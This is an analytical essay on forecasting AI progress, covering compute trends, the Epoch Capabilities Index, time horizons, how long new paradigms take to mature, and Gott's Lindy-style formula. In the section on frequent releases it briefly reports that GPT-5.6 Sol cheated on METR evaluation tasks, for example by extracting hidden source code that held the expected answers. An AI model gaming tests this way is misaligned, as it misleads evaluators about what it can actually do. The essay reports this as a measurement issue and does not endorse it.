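|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> | – | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 160 | 9 seconds | 4 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 70 | 5.4 minutes | 36 |
| GPT-5 | about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3 | 137 minutes | 25 |

Some of these figures are rough. GPT-2's depends on how many times OpenAI ran through the training text, which estimates put at 12 to 100. GPT-5's could be anywhere from 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Even so, larger increases in compute clearly didn't correspond to larger gains in ability. The biggest increase in compute came with the smallest increase in time horizon, and GPT-5 improved greatly on GPT-4 with only about three times the compute.

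If GPT-5 had kept to the old pattern, training it would have taken about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI. A standard laptop would need 30 million years to do that many. GPT-4.5 came closer to that figure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at about a third of their top speed, that comes to between 1 and 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

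GPT-5 did better with less compute because OpenAI had found a more efficient way to use it. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they learned how to train models to reason, and tripling the small amount of post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling the much larger amount used for pre-training. Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could produce an equally good model.

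OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, since competitors were catching up and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI also thought the savings couldn't last. Developers were increasing post-training compute about tenfold every four months, and at that rate post-training would soon make up much of the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

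In February 2025, people were already arguing about what "GPT-5" meant. One forum user had pointed out that the wait for a new GPT had roughly doubled each time, which would put GPT-5 in the autumn of 2028 if the pattern continued. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just announced that GPT-5 would come within months, as a system that combined much of the company's technology, including o3. Another user replied that this GPT-5 was a product, unrelated to the hypothetical model a hundred times the size of GPT-4 that people had been waiting for. The data centers that could train such a model were only just coming online, so it would probably appear in 2026.

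The second user was right about the compute, but the product increased the time horizon about as much as the previous generation had. Someone who ignored it while waiting for the hundredfold model would have missed a lot of progress.

GPT-6 Astra may not be that model either. Its training run was OpenAI's largest so far, which bears out Epoch AI's prediction, but the total number of operations is unknown. Suppose that 100,000 of its chips ran for 100 days, each doing 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, which is reasonable for recent hardware. They would do about 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, roughly 40 times GPT-4's total and 14 times GPT-5's. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, because the run may have been longer or shorter and the chips faster or more numerous. But it is very unlikely to be near 2 × 10<sup>29</sup>, the total after two successive 100-fold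 increases from GPT-4, because the same chips would need more than sixty years to do that many operations.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Forecasters can avoid depending on version numbers by putting all models on a single scale and tracking the best score over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this even for models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If an old model and a middling one were both tested on an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new one were both tested on a hard benchmark, the middling model's scores make it possible to compare the other two.

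The method gives each model one number for its capability, like a chess player's rating. It gives each benchmark two numbers, one for its difficulty and one for how quickly scores rise as models improve. Scores on a benchmark should follow an S-shaped curve, from chance for models far below its difficulty to nearly 100% for models far above it. A program looks for the numbers that best fit actual scores from around 40 benchmarks and 200 models.

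Epoch AI publishes a version of this as the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. In Epoch AI's data from the end of 2025, the original GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-4.5 scores 137. So the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 24 points, and GPT-4.5 was about halfway.

Epoch AI also used the index to test whether progress had sped up. It took the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025 and compared the fit of a single straight line with that of two lines that meet at a bend. The best fit had a bend in April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The data are consistent with a speedup of 1.3 to 3.1 times, starting between March 2023 and August 2024.

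The most likely cause is the arrival of models that reason at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the record has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way. The bend comes five months too early for this explanation, but the method may have caused that. The new models brought a sudden jump as well as a faster rise, and because the method fits two lines that have to meet, it can only fit the jump by starting the steeper line before the jump happens.

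Epoch AI's follow-up, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of them: the index, the logarithm of the time horizon and a combination of mathematics tests. The best predictions came from separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several other curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is still uncertain.

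The exception was WeirdML, a test in which models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Its results fit a single straight line, possibly because developers hadn't trained models for such conditions, or because the test had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and the new training methods work best. Abilities that are harder to check may not have improved any faster.

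The problem of scale also applies to the index, where stretching or squeezing the scale can make a gradual speedup appear or disappear. Smooth rescaling can't remove a sudden speedup, though, because the score is the same just before and just after the change, so rescaling multiplies both rates by the same *f*′(*y*). If the rate of progress suddenly nearly doubled, it did so on any smooth scale. But with only 17 points and wide error ranges, it is hard to tell a sudden speedup from a gradual one.

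### Frequent releases and unreleased models

In 2026, much of the progress came between whole-number versions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June, scores 162 on the index, and GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, scores 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). OpenAI's models gained 16 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6, 12 of them by GPT-5.6. Anyone who compared only whole-number versions would have seen a year's progress as a single jump.

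GPT-6 Astra did stand out on some narrower measures. It scored a record 170 on the mathematics part of the index, but only 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests how well the model solves problems without first writing out any reasoning. Its 50% time horizon on these tasks was probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra was therefore a small step on the broad index but several years' worth of expected progress on this narrow test.

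Capabilities can also change a lot between minor versions. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that the time horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, since the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours. METR found that excluding the few publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to about 7 hours.

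For GPT-5.6 Sol, the size of the step depended on how METR treated cheating. In some attempts the model broke the rules, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if these attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The first estimate is about three times GPT-5's 214 minutes, and the second is more than 75 times.

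METR updated its measurements again on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new set includes much longer tasks, and Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, that is about 11 times GPT-5's horizon, though the comparison is approximate because the tasks changed.

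Google has been releasing models even more quickly. Gemini 4 Neon, which came out on 18 November 2026, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By then OpenAI had followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Releasing models more often can make progress look faster. Suppose a company's best model improves by one point a month. If the company releases a model once a year, the public version is on average six months, or six points, behind. Switching to monthly releases cuts the average lag to half a month, so the best public score gains an extra five or six points during the switch even though research has not sped up. Epoch AI checked for this effect by drawing straight lines between record-setting releases and counting progress by the day, and the speedup remained.

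The public record also leaves out models that companies haven't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts that METR assessed progress at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and found that it had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. Globaia notes that METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's published estimate, mainly because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. A forecaster outside the company would have had only the lower figure.

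### Progress per year and per unit of compute

Dividing by time makes generations of different lengths easier to compare. The table uses the revised time horizon for GPT-5, and GPT-6's figures assume the 40-hour week.

| | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | GPT-5 to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 33.5 | 28.8 | 12.9 |
| Increase in time horizon | 23-fold | 61-fold | about 11-fold |
| Months per doubling | 7.4 | 4.9 | about 3.7 |
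| Points on the index | – | 24 | 16 |
| Points per year | – | 10 | 15 |

Measured by time horizon, GPT-6 was the smallest of the three steps but also the fastest. Progress might therefore seem to be running out when measured per generation, but speeding up when measured per year. The yearly rate is more useful for predicting what AI will be able to do by a particular date, because OpenAI can change the length of a generation. But the yearly rate has changed too, so a forecaster still has to decide which years to extrapolate from.

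Another option is to measure progress against compute, but raw training compute works badly for this, as GPT-5 shows. Epoch AI avoids relying on model names by counting how many notable models pass a fixed amount of training compute. The first model in its data to pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected that about 30 would have done so by the start of 2027. This count measures how quickly large training runs are becoming common, but not how good the resulting models are.

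Effective compute is meant to solve this by also counting better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimate that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Over the 2.4 years between GPT-4 and GPT-5, that would make each operation about 74 times as effective. Together with the threefold increase in raw compute, this gives a 230-fold increase in effective compute, or about 2.4 orders of magnitude. GPT-5's 24-point gain is then about 10 points per order of magnitude.

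This figure is somewhat circular, however, because Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress from how much better models had become at a given amount of compute. If models improve unexpectedly, the estimate of algorithmic progress goes up, and so does effective compute. Progress per unit of effective compute will therefore tend to look steady whatever happens. A forecast of steady progress is a real prediction only if the forecaster estimates future algorithmic progress separately, before seeing the models.

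All these units are also limited by the tests behind them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models with the highest scores on its index.

The gap may also be growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from index scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026. Someone forecasting when AI will be able to do that kind of work would need a doubling time specific to it, and so far there are only a few months of data to estimate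 one from.

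## How long does a new AI idea take to mature?

Benchmark scores and time horizons track how today's kind of AI is improving. They are less useful to forecasters who think AGI will need a new paradigm, because nobody can chart the progress of an approach that doesn't work yet. These forecasters have to rely instead on how long earlier AI ideas took to mature.

In October 2025, Bouchard and Steven Byrnes, who both doubted that language models would become AGI, disagreed on the Effective Altruism Forum about how quickly a new paradigm could get there. In a post mostly about the weaknesses of language models, Bouchard put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. Bouchard expected a better paradigm to come along eventually, but thought that even if someone conceived of it soon, it was extremely unlikely to become working AGI in seven years. Byrnes, a physicist who now researches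 AI safety at the Astera Institute, replied that language models had gone from obscurity to olympiad mathematics in about seven years.

### Seven years of language models

Byrnes described how the rise of large language models would have sounded to someone in 2018. Almost nobody took the approach seriously then, and it amounted to a paper or two. AI couldn't yet pass an eighth-grade science test. Within seven years, people would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the approach and write 40,000 papers about it, and the models would pass PhD qualifying exams and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for high-school students. Byrnes wrote that anyone in 2018 would have called this extremely unlikely. His dates are right, since GPT-1 came out in June 2018 and models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the olympiad's gold-medal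 standard in July 2025.

Bouchard replied that if language models are a path to AGI, the example supports a longer interval. Seven years after the proof of concept, language models still weren't AGI, and people with short timelines thought they needed another two to seven years. That makes nine to fourteen years from proof of concept to AGI. The reply still holds in late 2026, even if Greg Brockman is right that OpenAI has reached AGI, because GPT-6 Astra came out more than eight years after GPT-1.

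Bouchard continued that if language models are not a path to AGI, the example only shows that AI can make a lot of progress in seven years, which Bouchard had taken for granted in 2018. A lot of progress may still not be enough, and we can't use the progress of language models to estimate how far a different approach would have to go.

Byrnes was objecting to Bouchard's confidence, not trying to prove that seven years would be enough. He argued that anyone who puts the chance below 10% should have a reason, and that the post hadn't given one. Some things in AI take less than seven years and others take more, so he suggested starting from around 50%. He later said he wouldn't have bothered to reply if Bouchard had written "under 20%".

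Bouchard accepted the complaint and said the claim was an intuition from years of watching AI and other fields. But Byrnes's 50% is also weakly supported. The same reasoning would give 50% for three years and 50% for twenty, since in each case some things in AI take less time and others take more. The three estimates can't all be right unless nothing matures between year three and year twenty.

Bouchard never gave a number for this step, and noted that the overall chance of AGI also depends on whether someone has already had the right idea, which seemed "basically unknowable". This makes the overall forecast of under 0.1% hard to defend. If there is a 10% chance that the right idea already exists, the chance that it matures in time would have to be under 1% to keep the overall chance below 0.1%. With Byrnes's 50%, the overall chance would be 5%, fifty times Bouchard's limit. Bouchard nevertheless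 repeated the forecast three weeks later in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), with a deadline of the end of 2032.

### Four decades of backpropagation

In a much slower example, Bouchard also counted 41 years from the invention of backpropagation in 1970 to AlexNet in 2011. Backpropagation calculates how much each parameter in a neural network contributed to an error, so that a training program can adjust all the parameters at once.

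Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish master's student, published the mathematics of backpropagation in 1970, 42 years before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012. The start date is harder to settle than the end date, because his thesis was about how rounding errors build up in a calculation, not about neural networks. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could teach a network useful features that nobody had programmed into it. Counting from their paper, the interval is 26 years.

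For much of that time, researchers lacked the data and chips to get good results. AlexNet's creators trained it on 1.2 million labeled photographs, using two graphics cards designed for video games, and nobody had either in 1986. So the interval reflects both how hard the idea was to develop and how long researchers waited for enough data and fast enough chips.

Another comparison gives 73 years, from the first mathematical model of a neural network in 1943 to AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Bouchard concluded that nobody knows which comparison is most apt, and that perhaps none is.

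### Chips, tools and trained people

Byrnes thought a new paradigm would, if anything, take less time to mature than the seven years language models took. In 2018, developers had far less compute, worse software and few experts in running a program across thousands of chips. A new paradigm could use the compute, software and expertise built up since then from the start.

Bouchard pointed out that PyTorch and JAX, two of the software tools Byrnes had mentioned, came out by the end of 2018. Byrnes answered that they had improved a great deal since then. For example, a feature added to PyTorch in 2023 can double the speed of a program, and developers now have much better software for organizing large training runs.

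Another forum member, titotal, doubted that all this would help. Developers have tuned their tools for the current paradigm, but the argument is about what happens if that paradigm fails, and a new one would probably have its own bottlenecks. To titotal, the argument was like claiming in 2020 that language models should arrive instantly because companies had put so much work into search engines.

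Byrnes replied that deep learning would have developed more slowly without work on search engines and cloud computing, which produced general software for running programs on many machines. Bouchard agreed about the general software but was much less sure about tools designed specifically for deep learning.

The graphics cards used to train AlexNet are a good precedent for Byrnes's side. They were designed for games, but they also suited deep learning because both involve doing huge numbers of simple calculations at once. A new paradigm could use today's data centers immediately if it mostly needs the same kind of calculation, but otherwise it might have to wait for new chips. Money and skilled programmers should be useful either way, and AI may also speed up the research.

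How much this matters depends on how much computation the new approach needs. Bouchard cited a common estimate that the brain does 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, about as many as each of the world's top three supercomputers. A large company could afford a machine like that, but most researchers with an unproven idea could not. Byrnes thinks a single gaming graphics card would be enough, even for training.

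A reader of one of Byrnes's essays estimated that the computation in a human lifetime takes roughly 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030. This estimate assumes 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for ten years. If the brain does a thousand times as many, as Bouchard's figure implies, the same computation would have cost $200 million in 2025. Only a few companies could test their ideas at full scale at that price, whereas thousands of research groups could do so for $30,000 a try.

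Bouchard also argued that researchers struggle to get funding for unusual ideas. Someone may already have published the key insight to AGI, failed to get funding and gone to work on a language model for a drive-through restaurant. Funding has since become easier to find, at least for famous researchers. Brown University (2026) reports that AMI Labs, a company founded by Yann LeCun, raised over $1 billion to develop an alternative to language models. Constantin (2026) reports that Richard Sutton left the company Keen to start his own laboratory. But LeCun and Sutton have both won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, so their success is weak evidence about an unknown researcher's prospects.

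### LeCun's and Sutton's own estimates

Bouchard thought LeCun and Sutton were a better guide than the history of language models, because each had published a plan for human-level AI in 2022 and had said how long it might take.

LeCun wants to build AI that learns how the world works and uses this knowledge to reason and plan. In March 2024, he said that getting all the parts to work together would take "at least a decade and probably much more" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), partly because researchers would run into problems they hadn't encountered yet. By that estimate, the system would be working in 2034 at the earliest, twelve years after his plan came out.

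Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He and two colleagues at the University of Alberta set out a twelve-step research plan called the Alberta Plan. Bouchard had seen Sutton give a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030, but couldn't tell whether "understanding" meant building it. In a 2025 interview, Sutton gave a 25% chance that someone will create human-like intelligence by 2030, which shows he meant building it, and a 50% chance by 2040, as reported in BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"*. The 2040 date is eighteen years after the Alberta Plan.

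Sutton's forecast is slower than seven years from paper to AGI, but much more optimistic than Bouchard's. If the chance per year is constant between 2030 and 2040, Sutton's figures imply about a 31% chance by the end of 2032, at least 300 times the chance Bouchard gives.

Bouchard thought of both researchers' dates as ambitious goals rather than forecasts. Sutton had said that we should strive for 2030 while knowing that we would probably fail, and LeCun had told people to distrust anyone who promised AGI in ten years, including himself. Bouchard added that many confident predictions about AI had turned out wrong. Byrnes replied that Sutton might be too optimistic but that nobody knew this, and that Sutton's estimate was hardly evidence that AGI by 2032 was extremely unlikely. In 1900, you could also have pointed to failed predictions to dismiss everyone who predicted airplanes, and you would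 have been wrong three years later.

In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called the second of his twelve steps almost the most important and hoped to achieve it in "the next couple years", which would be about six years after the plan. Javed, who founded the new laboratory with him, thought their goal of running a trillion-parameter mind on 20 watts could be possible in five to ten years, or nine to fourteen years after the plan. His estimate concerns energy use rather than the arrival of AGI.

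### Could a new approach stay obscure until it succeeds?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) rejects long intervals for a more radical reason. He predicts that the next paradigm will resemble the way the brain learns and will seem irrelevant to AGI until shortly before it produces superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything. He expects no more than two years, and perhaps almost no time, between when the paradigm first seems relevant and when it produces superintelligence. The research in between might take 30 person-years or less.

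He bases this on a difference in how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, so they became useful early, but he expects them to struggle to go much beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out from scratch, so it would look unimpressive for a long time, especially next to language models. But whatever let it reach human-level understanding would probably take it further with little extra work. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which learned by playing against itself. It was hard to build a program that could reach the level of a skilled human this way, but getting from there to far beyond any human took little more work.

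Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in fields where people stand to make a lot of money, because someone usually finds the idea earlier. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. An idea can also attract attention suddenly long before it works fully, as deep learning did in 2012. Researchers then spent well over a decade and enormous sums improving it. Byrnes thinks language models needed that long because they depend so heavily on data and compute, and that a brain-like AI wouldn't need as long, though nobody can check this until someone builds one.

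Byrnes agrees with what Bouchard's sentence literally says, that AGI is unlikely within seven years of an idea's conception. He thinks superintelligence comes much more than seven years after the first obscure paper on the approach that leads to it. His own claim is about the time from the last obscure paper, when the approach is about to become impressive. Some researchers have worked on little-known approaches for decades, and one of these may already be close to that point, so he doesn't accept that Bouchard's claim makes AGI unlikely by 2032.

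Byrnes isn't confident that it will happen by then, though. In June 2025 he guessed that the next paradigm was 5 to 25 years away. In February 2026, in *interview with steven byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he admitted that he would probably have been surprised by how much language models could do, and he stopped predicting that they would plateau. He still expected that they would remain weaker than people in some ways and that a different paradigm would overtake them.

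### Five ideas that worked

Bouchard and Byrnes each picked one or two examples, but a longer list needs consistent start and end points. In the table, each interval starts when researchers first showed that the idea worked in something like its present form, and ends when either most of the field accepted the idea or it reached the general public.

The interval for backpropagation runs from the 1986 paper to AlexNet. Convolutional networks, which search for the same small patterns all over an image, also matured with AlexNet, which was a convolutional network. Their interval starts in 1989, when LeCun and colleagues trained one to read handwritten zip codes.

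The transformer and reinforcement learning from human feedback both took from their 2017 papers to ChatGPT to mature. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, and a training program then rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and published their paper on the same day as the transformer paper.

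The interval for reasoning models starts in January 2022, when Google researchers showed that large models solved more math problems when worked examples in the prompt led them to write out their steps. It ends in September 2024 with o1-preview, which OpenAI trained to reason at length.

| Idea | Start and end | Years | Years from an earlier start | Years to an earlier end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
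| Backpropagation | 1986 paper to AlexNet | 26 | 42 (Linnainmaa's thesis, 1970) | 10 (check reading, 1996) |
| Convolutional networks | Zip-code reader to AlexNet | 23 | 32 (neocognitron, 1980) | 6.5 (check reading, 1996) |
| Transformer | 2017 paper to ChatGPT | 5.5 | 8 (attention, 2014) | 2.4 (Google Search, 2019) |
| Learning from human feedback | 2017 paper to ChatGPT | 5.5 | 14 (Tetris program, 2008) | 4.6 (InstructGPT, 2022) |
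| Reasoning models | Worked examples to o1-preview | 2.6 | 7.3 (algebra model, 2017) | – |

The alternative dates are also defensible. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima published the neocognitron, which had the layout of a convolutional network but learned without backpropagation. Attention, the transformer's central mechanism, first appeared in a translation program in 2014. In 2008, two researchers let people train a Tetris-playing program by approving or disapproving of its moves. In 2017, other researchers trained a model to explain its answers to algebra problems.

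An idea's maturation could also be measured to an earlier point, when the idea enters practical use. American banks started using a convolutional network to read checks in 1996. Google put a transformer into its search engine in 2019, and OpenAI made InstructGPT, a model trained with human feedback, the default in its API for developers in January 2022.

In the main column, three of the five ideas matured within seven years, and the median is 5.5 years. With the earlier starts, none matured within seven years, and the median is 14 years. With the earlier ends, four did, and the median is 4.6 years. Someone could therefore argue for or against seven years using only accurate dates, by choosing which starts and ends to use.

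Moving the end point later matters even more. Every interval in the table ends when an idea became useful, but Bouchard and Byrnes were arguing about AGI. If the end point is AGI, the transformer's interval had reached nine and a half years by December 2026 and, by most definitions of AGI, had still not ended.

### Ideas that failed or haven't finished

The table contains only ideas that succeeded. Four months after the transformer paper, Hinton and two colleagues published a design for image recognition called capsule networks. It attracted a lot of attention but never came into wide use. A fair sample of ideas from 2017 would include it, along with hundreds that few people remember.

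Suppose that out of a hundred promising ideas, three mature within seven years, two take longer and the rest never work. Counting only the successes would give a 60% chance of maturing within seven years, but the chance for a new idea would be 3%. Byrnes can fairly reply that he was asking about an idea that does lead to AGI, so the failures don't count. But nobody can tell in advance which idea that is, so a forecaster who has a particular approach in mind, such as LeCun's or Sutton's, has to include the chance that it never works.

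The dates create a less obvious bias. The newest ideas in the table matured fastest, but this doesn't show that AI research has sped up, because an idea from 2022 can be in a table drawn up in 2026 only if it matured in under five years. Suppose that half of all good ideas always take 5 years to mature and half take 25. By the end of 2026, all the good ideas from the 1990s would have matured, in an average of 15 years, but only the quick half of those from the 2010s would have, in an average of 5. Comparing the two decades would wrongly suggest that ideas now mature three times as fast.

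Some of the speedup may still be real, since Byrnes is right that researchers now have resources that Rumelhart and his colleagues lacked. Reasoning models also had a head start because they improved existing language models. Their 2.6 years are better evidence of how quickly developers can upgrade a working paradigm than of how quickly they can replace it.

### Possible, likely or neither?

Five cases would be too few even if the sample were fair. In the column least favorable to Byrnes, none of the five ideas matured within seven years. But if each idea had a 45% chance of doing so, all five would still miss about one time in twenty, since 0.55<sup>5</sup> is about 0.05. By the same standard, ruling out a chance of 10% or higher would take 29 misses in a row, and ruling out a chance of 0.1% or higher would take about 3,000. The five cases also aren't independent, because two of them end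 with AlexNet and two with ChatGPT.

Some ideas have gone from a first demonstration to transforming the field in less than seven years, so Byrnes is right that seven years isn't an absurd guess. But the intervals don't show that it's likely, because they depend on which dates are chosen, they leave out ideas that failed, and none of the ideas has led to an undisputed AGI. They don't justify Bouchard's confidence either. A forecaster who gives a probability below 10% needs another kind of argument, such as a reason to think that AGI requires several new ideas that have to come one after another.

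The deadline makes the test harder for ideas that nobody has had yet. Scott Alexander, a blogger, has tried to use the gaps between earlier breakthroughs to estimate when the next one will come, but an idea also needs time to mature after it arrives. An idea that researchers first demonstrate at the start of 2030 would have three years to become AGI by the end of 2032. In the main column of the table, only reasoning models matured that quickly, and they didn't start from scratch.

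## When is the next breakthrough due, judging by the last ones?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander used how long ago the last big ideas in AI arrived to estimate how long the next one might take. He was answering people who say that AGI must be too far off to worry about because language models can't become AGI and a new paradigm is needed. He accepted for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, but denied that this puts it in the distant future.

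### Counting from the transformer

Alexander traced today's models back through neural networks in the 1950s, the multilayer perceptron (a neural network with extra layers between its input and output) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained with human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. He pictured these advances as a family tree and asked where AGI would branch off. He thought AGI would very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. Yann LeCun also expects the first AGI to use deep learning, but not language models, so he is waiting for an advance about as big as the transformer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, thinks AGI will combine deep learning with something else, which might take an advance as big as deep learning.

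Alexander estimated the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will continue for about as long as it already has. The transformer was nine years old and deep learning was sixteen, so he expected another advance the size of the transformer in about nine years and one the size of deep learning in about sixteen. He gave a 25% chance of the first within three years and a 25% chance of the second within five. He pointed out that people who think language models are enough to reach AGI expect to wait about that long for it.

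Lindy's law is named after Lindy's, a New York restaurant where comedians used to discuss their work. The journalist Albert Goldman came up with it some sixty years ago, according to *Lindy’s Law and the Longevity of Scientific Theories* (2025). He meant that comedians who appeared on television too often used up their material and didn't last, which is close to the opposite of today's version. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander also applies the modern version to trends, in reply to people who dismiss rising curves because every exponential eventually flattens out.

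### Gott and the Berlin Wall

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott found a way to derive the rule. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and assumed that he wasn't seeing it at any special point in its life. There was then a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its life. If he was at the start of that half, a quarter of the Wall's life had passed and it would stand for another 24 years. If he was at the end, three quarters had passed and it had two years and eight months left. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* recounts that he told a friend there was a 50% chance the Wall's remaining life would fall between those two figures, and it came down twenty years later.

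The general formula takes only a few steps. Suppose an interval has lasted *T* years so far and will end after *t* more or sooner. Its total length is then at most *T* + *t*, so the fraction that has already passed is at least *T*/(*T* + *t*). If we are observing at a random moment, that fraction is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that it is at least *T*/(*T* + *t*) is therefore

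1 − *T*/(*T* + *t*) = *t*/(*T* + *t*)

For the transformer, *T* is 9. The chance of an equally big advance is 25% (3/12) within three years, 50% (9/18) within nine, and 75% (27/36) within 27. The table gives the corresponding chances for the other landmarks on Alexander's list.

| Last landmark | Years by 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
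| Chatbots (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multilayer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Gott liked to give 95% ranges, which run from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. For the next breakthrough like the transformer, that means a wait of between twelve weeks and 351 years. The formula makes long waits likely enough that the average wait is infinite, so Alexander's nine years can only be a median.

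His 25% is also the chance that the idea arrives, not that it becomes AGI. His post came 6.6 years before the end of 2032, which gives a 42% chance of another breakthrough like the transformer by then. If it took five and a half years to mature, as the transformer did before ChatGPT, it would have to arrive by the middle of 2027 to be ready by the end of 2032, and the chance of that was only 11%. Alexander thinks the delay would be much shorter, because most of those years went into scaling up and the companies now have the computers. Byrnes likewise argues that today's chips and tools would suit a new approach.

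### Was May 2026 a random moment?

The predicted wait depends heavily on which landmark counts as the last one. If it is the reasoning models of 2024, the median wait is two years instead of nine. Alexander can reply that reasoning models were a smaller step than the transformer, and that he is waiting for something as big as the transformer. But the importance of an advance takes time to become clear. The transformer paper was mostly about translation, and few people in 2019 would have put it on a list with deep learning. A forecaster who leaves out recent advances because they don't look historic yet will count from too early a date and predict too long a wait.

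People also don't ask about the next breakthrough at random times, since far more people work on AI now than in 2017. If the number who ask doubles every three years, about half of everyone who ever asks will ask in the three years before the breakthrough. By Gott's reasoning, a typical asker should expect a short wait.

Alexander's list provides past cases for testing the rule. In 2009, 42 years after the multilayer perceptron, the rule would have given a 1 in 43 chance of a major advance within a year, and Alexander dates deep learning to 2010. But 2009 is the least favorable year for testing the rule, because its estimate is always lowest just before a breakthrough. The estimate is highest just after one. A year after the transformer, the rule would have given even odds of another landmark within a year, and the next one came four years after that.

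The physicist Carlton Caves has a more basic objection. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he explains that the assumption of a random moment supports Gott's formula only while the age is unknown. After that, the forecast depends on how long such things usually last. If you walk into a two-hour film at a random point, there is a 50% chance that at least half of it is still to come. Once somebody tells you that it started 90 minutes ago, you know that 30 minutes are left, but Gott's formula would still give a 50% chance of at least another 90.

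Gott's formula then gives the right answer only if the share of intervals that last beyond *T* years is proportional to 1/*T*. For example, half as many intervals would have to last beyond 18 years as beyond 9, and a quarter as many beyond 36. Caves concludes that people should use the formula only for things with no identifiable time scale.

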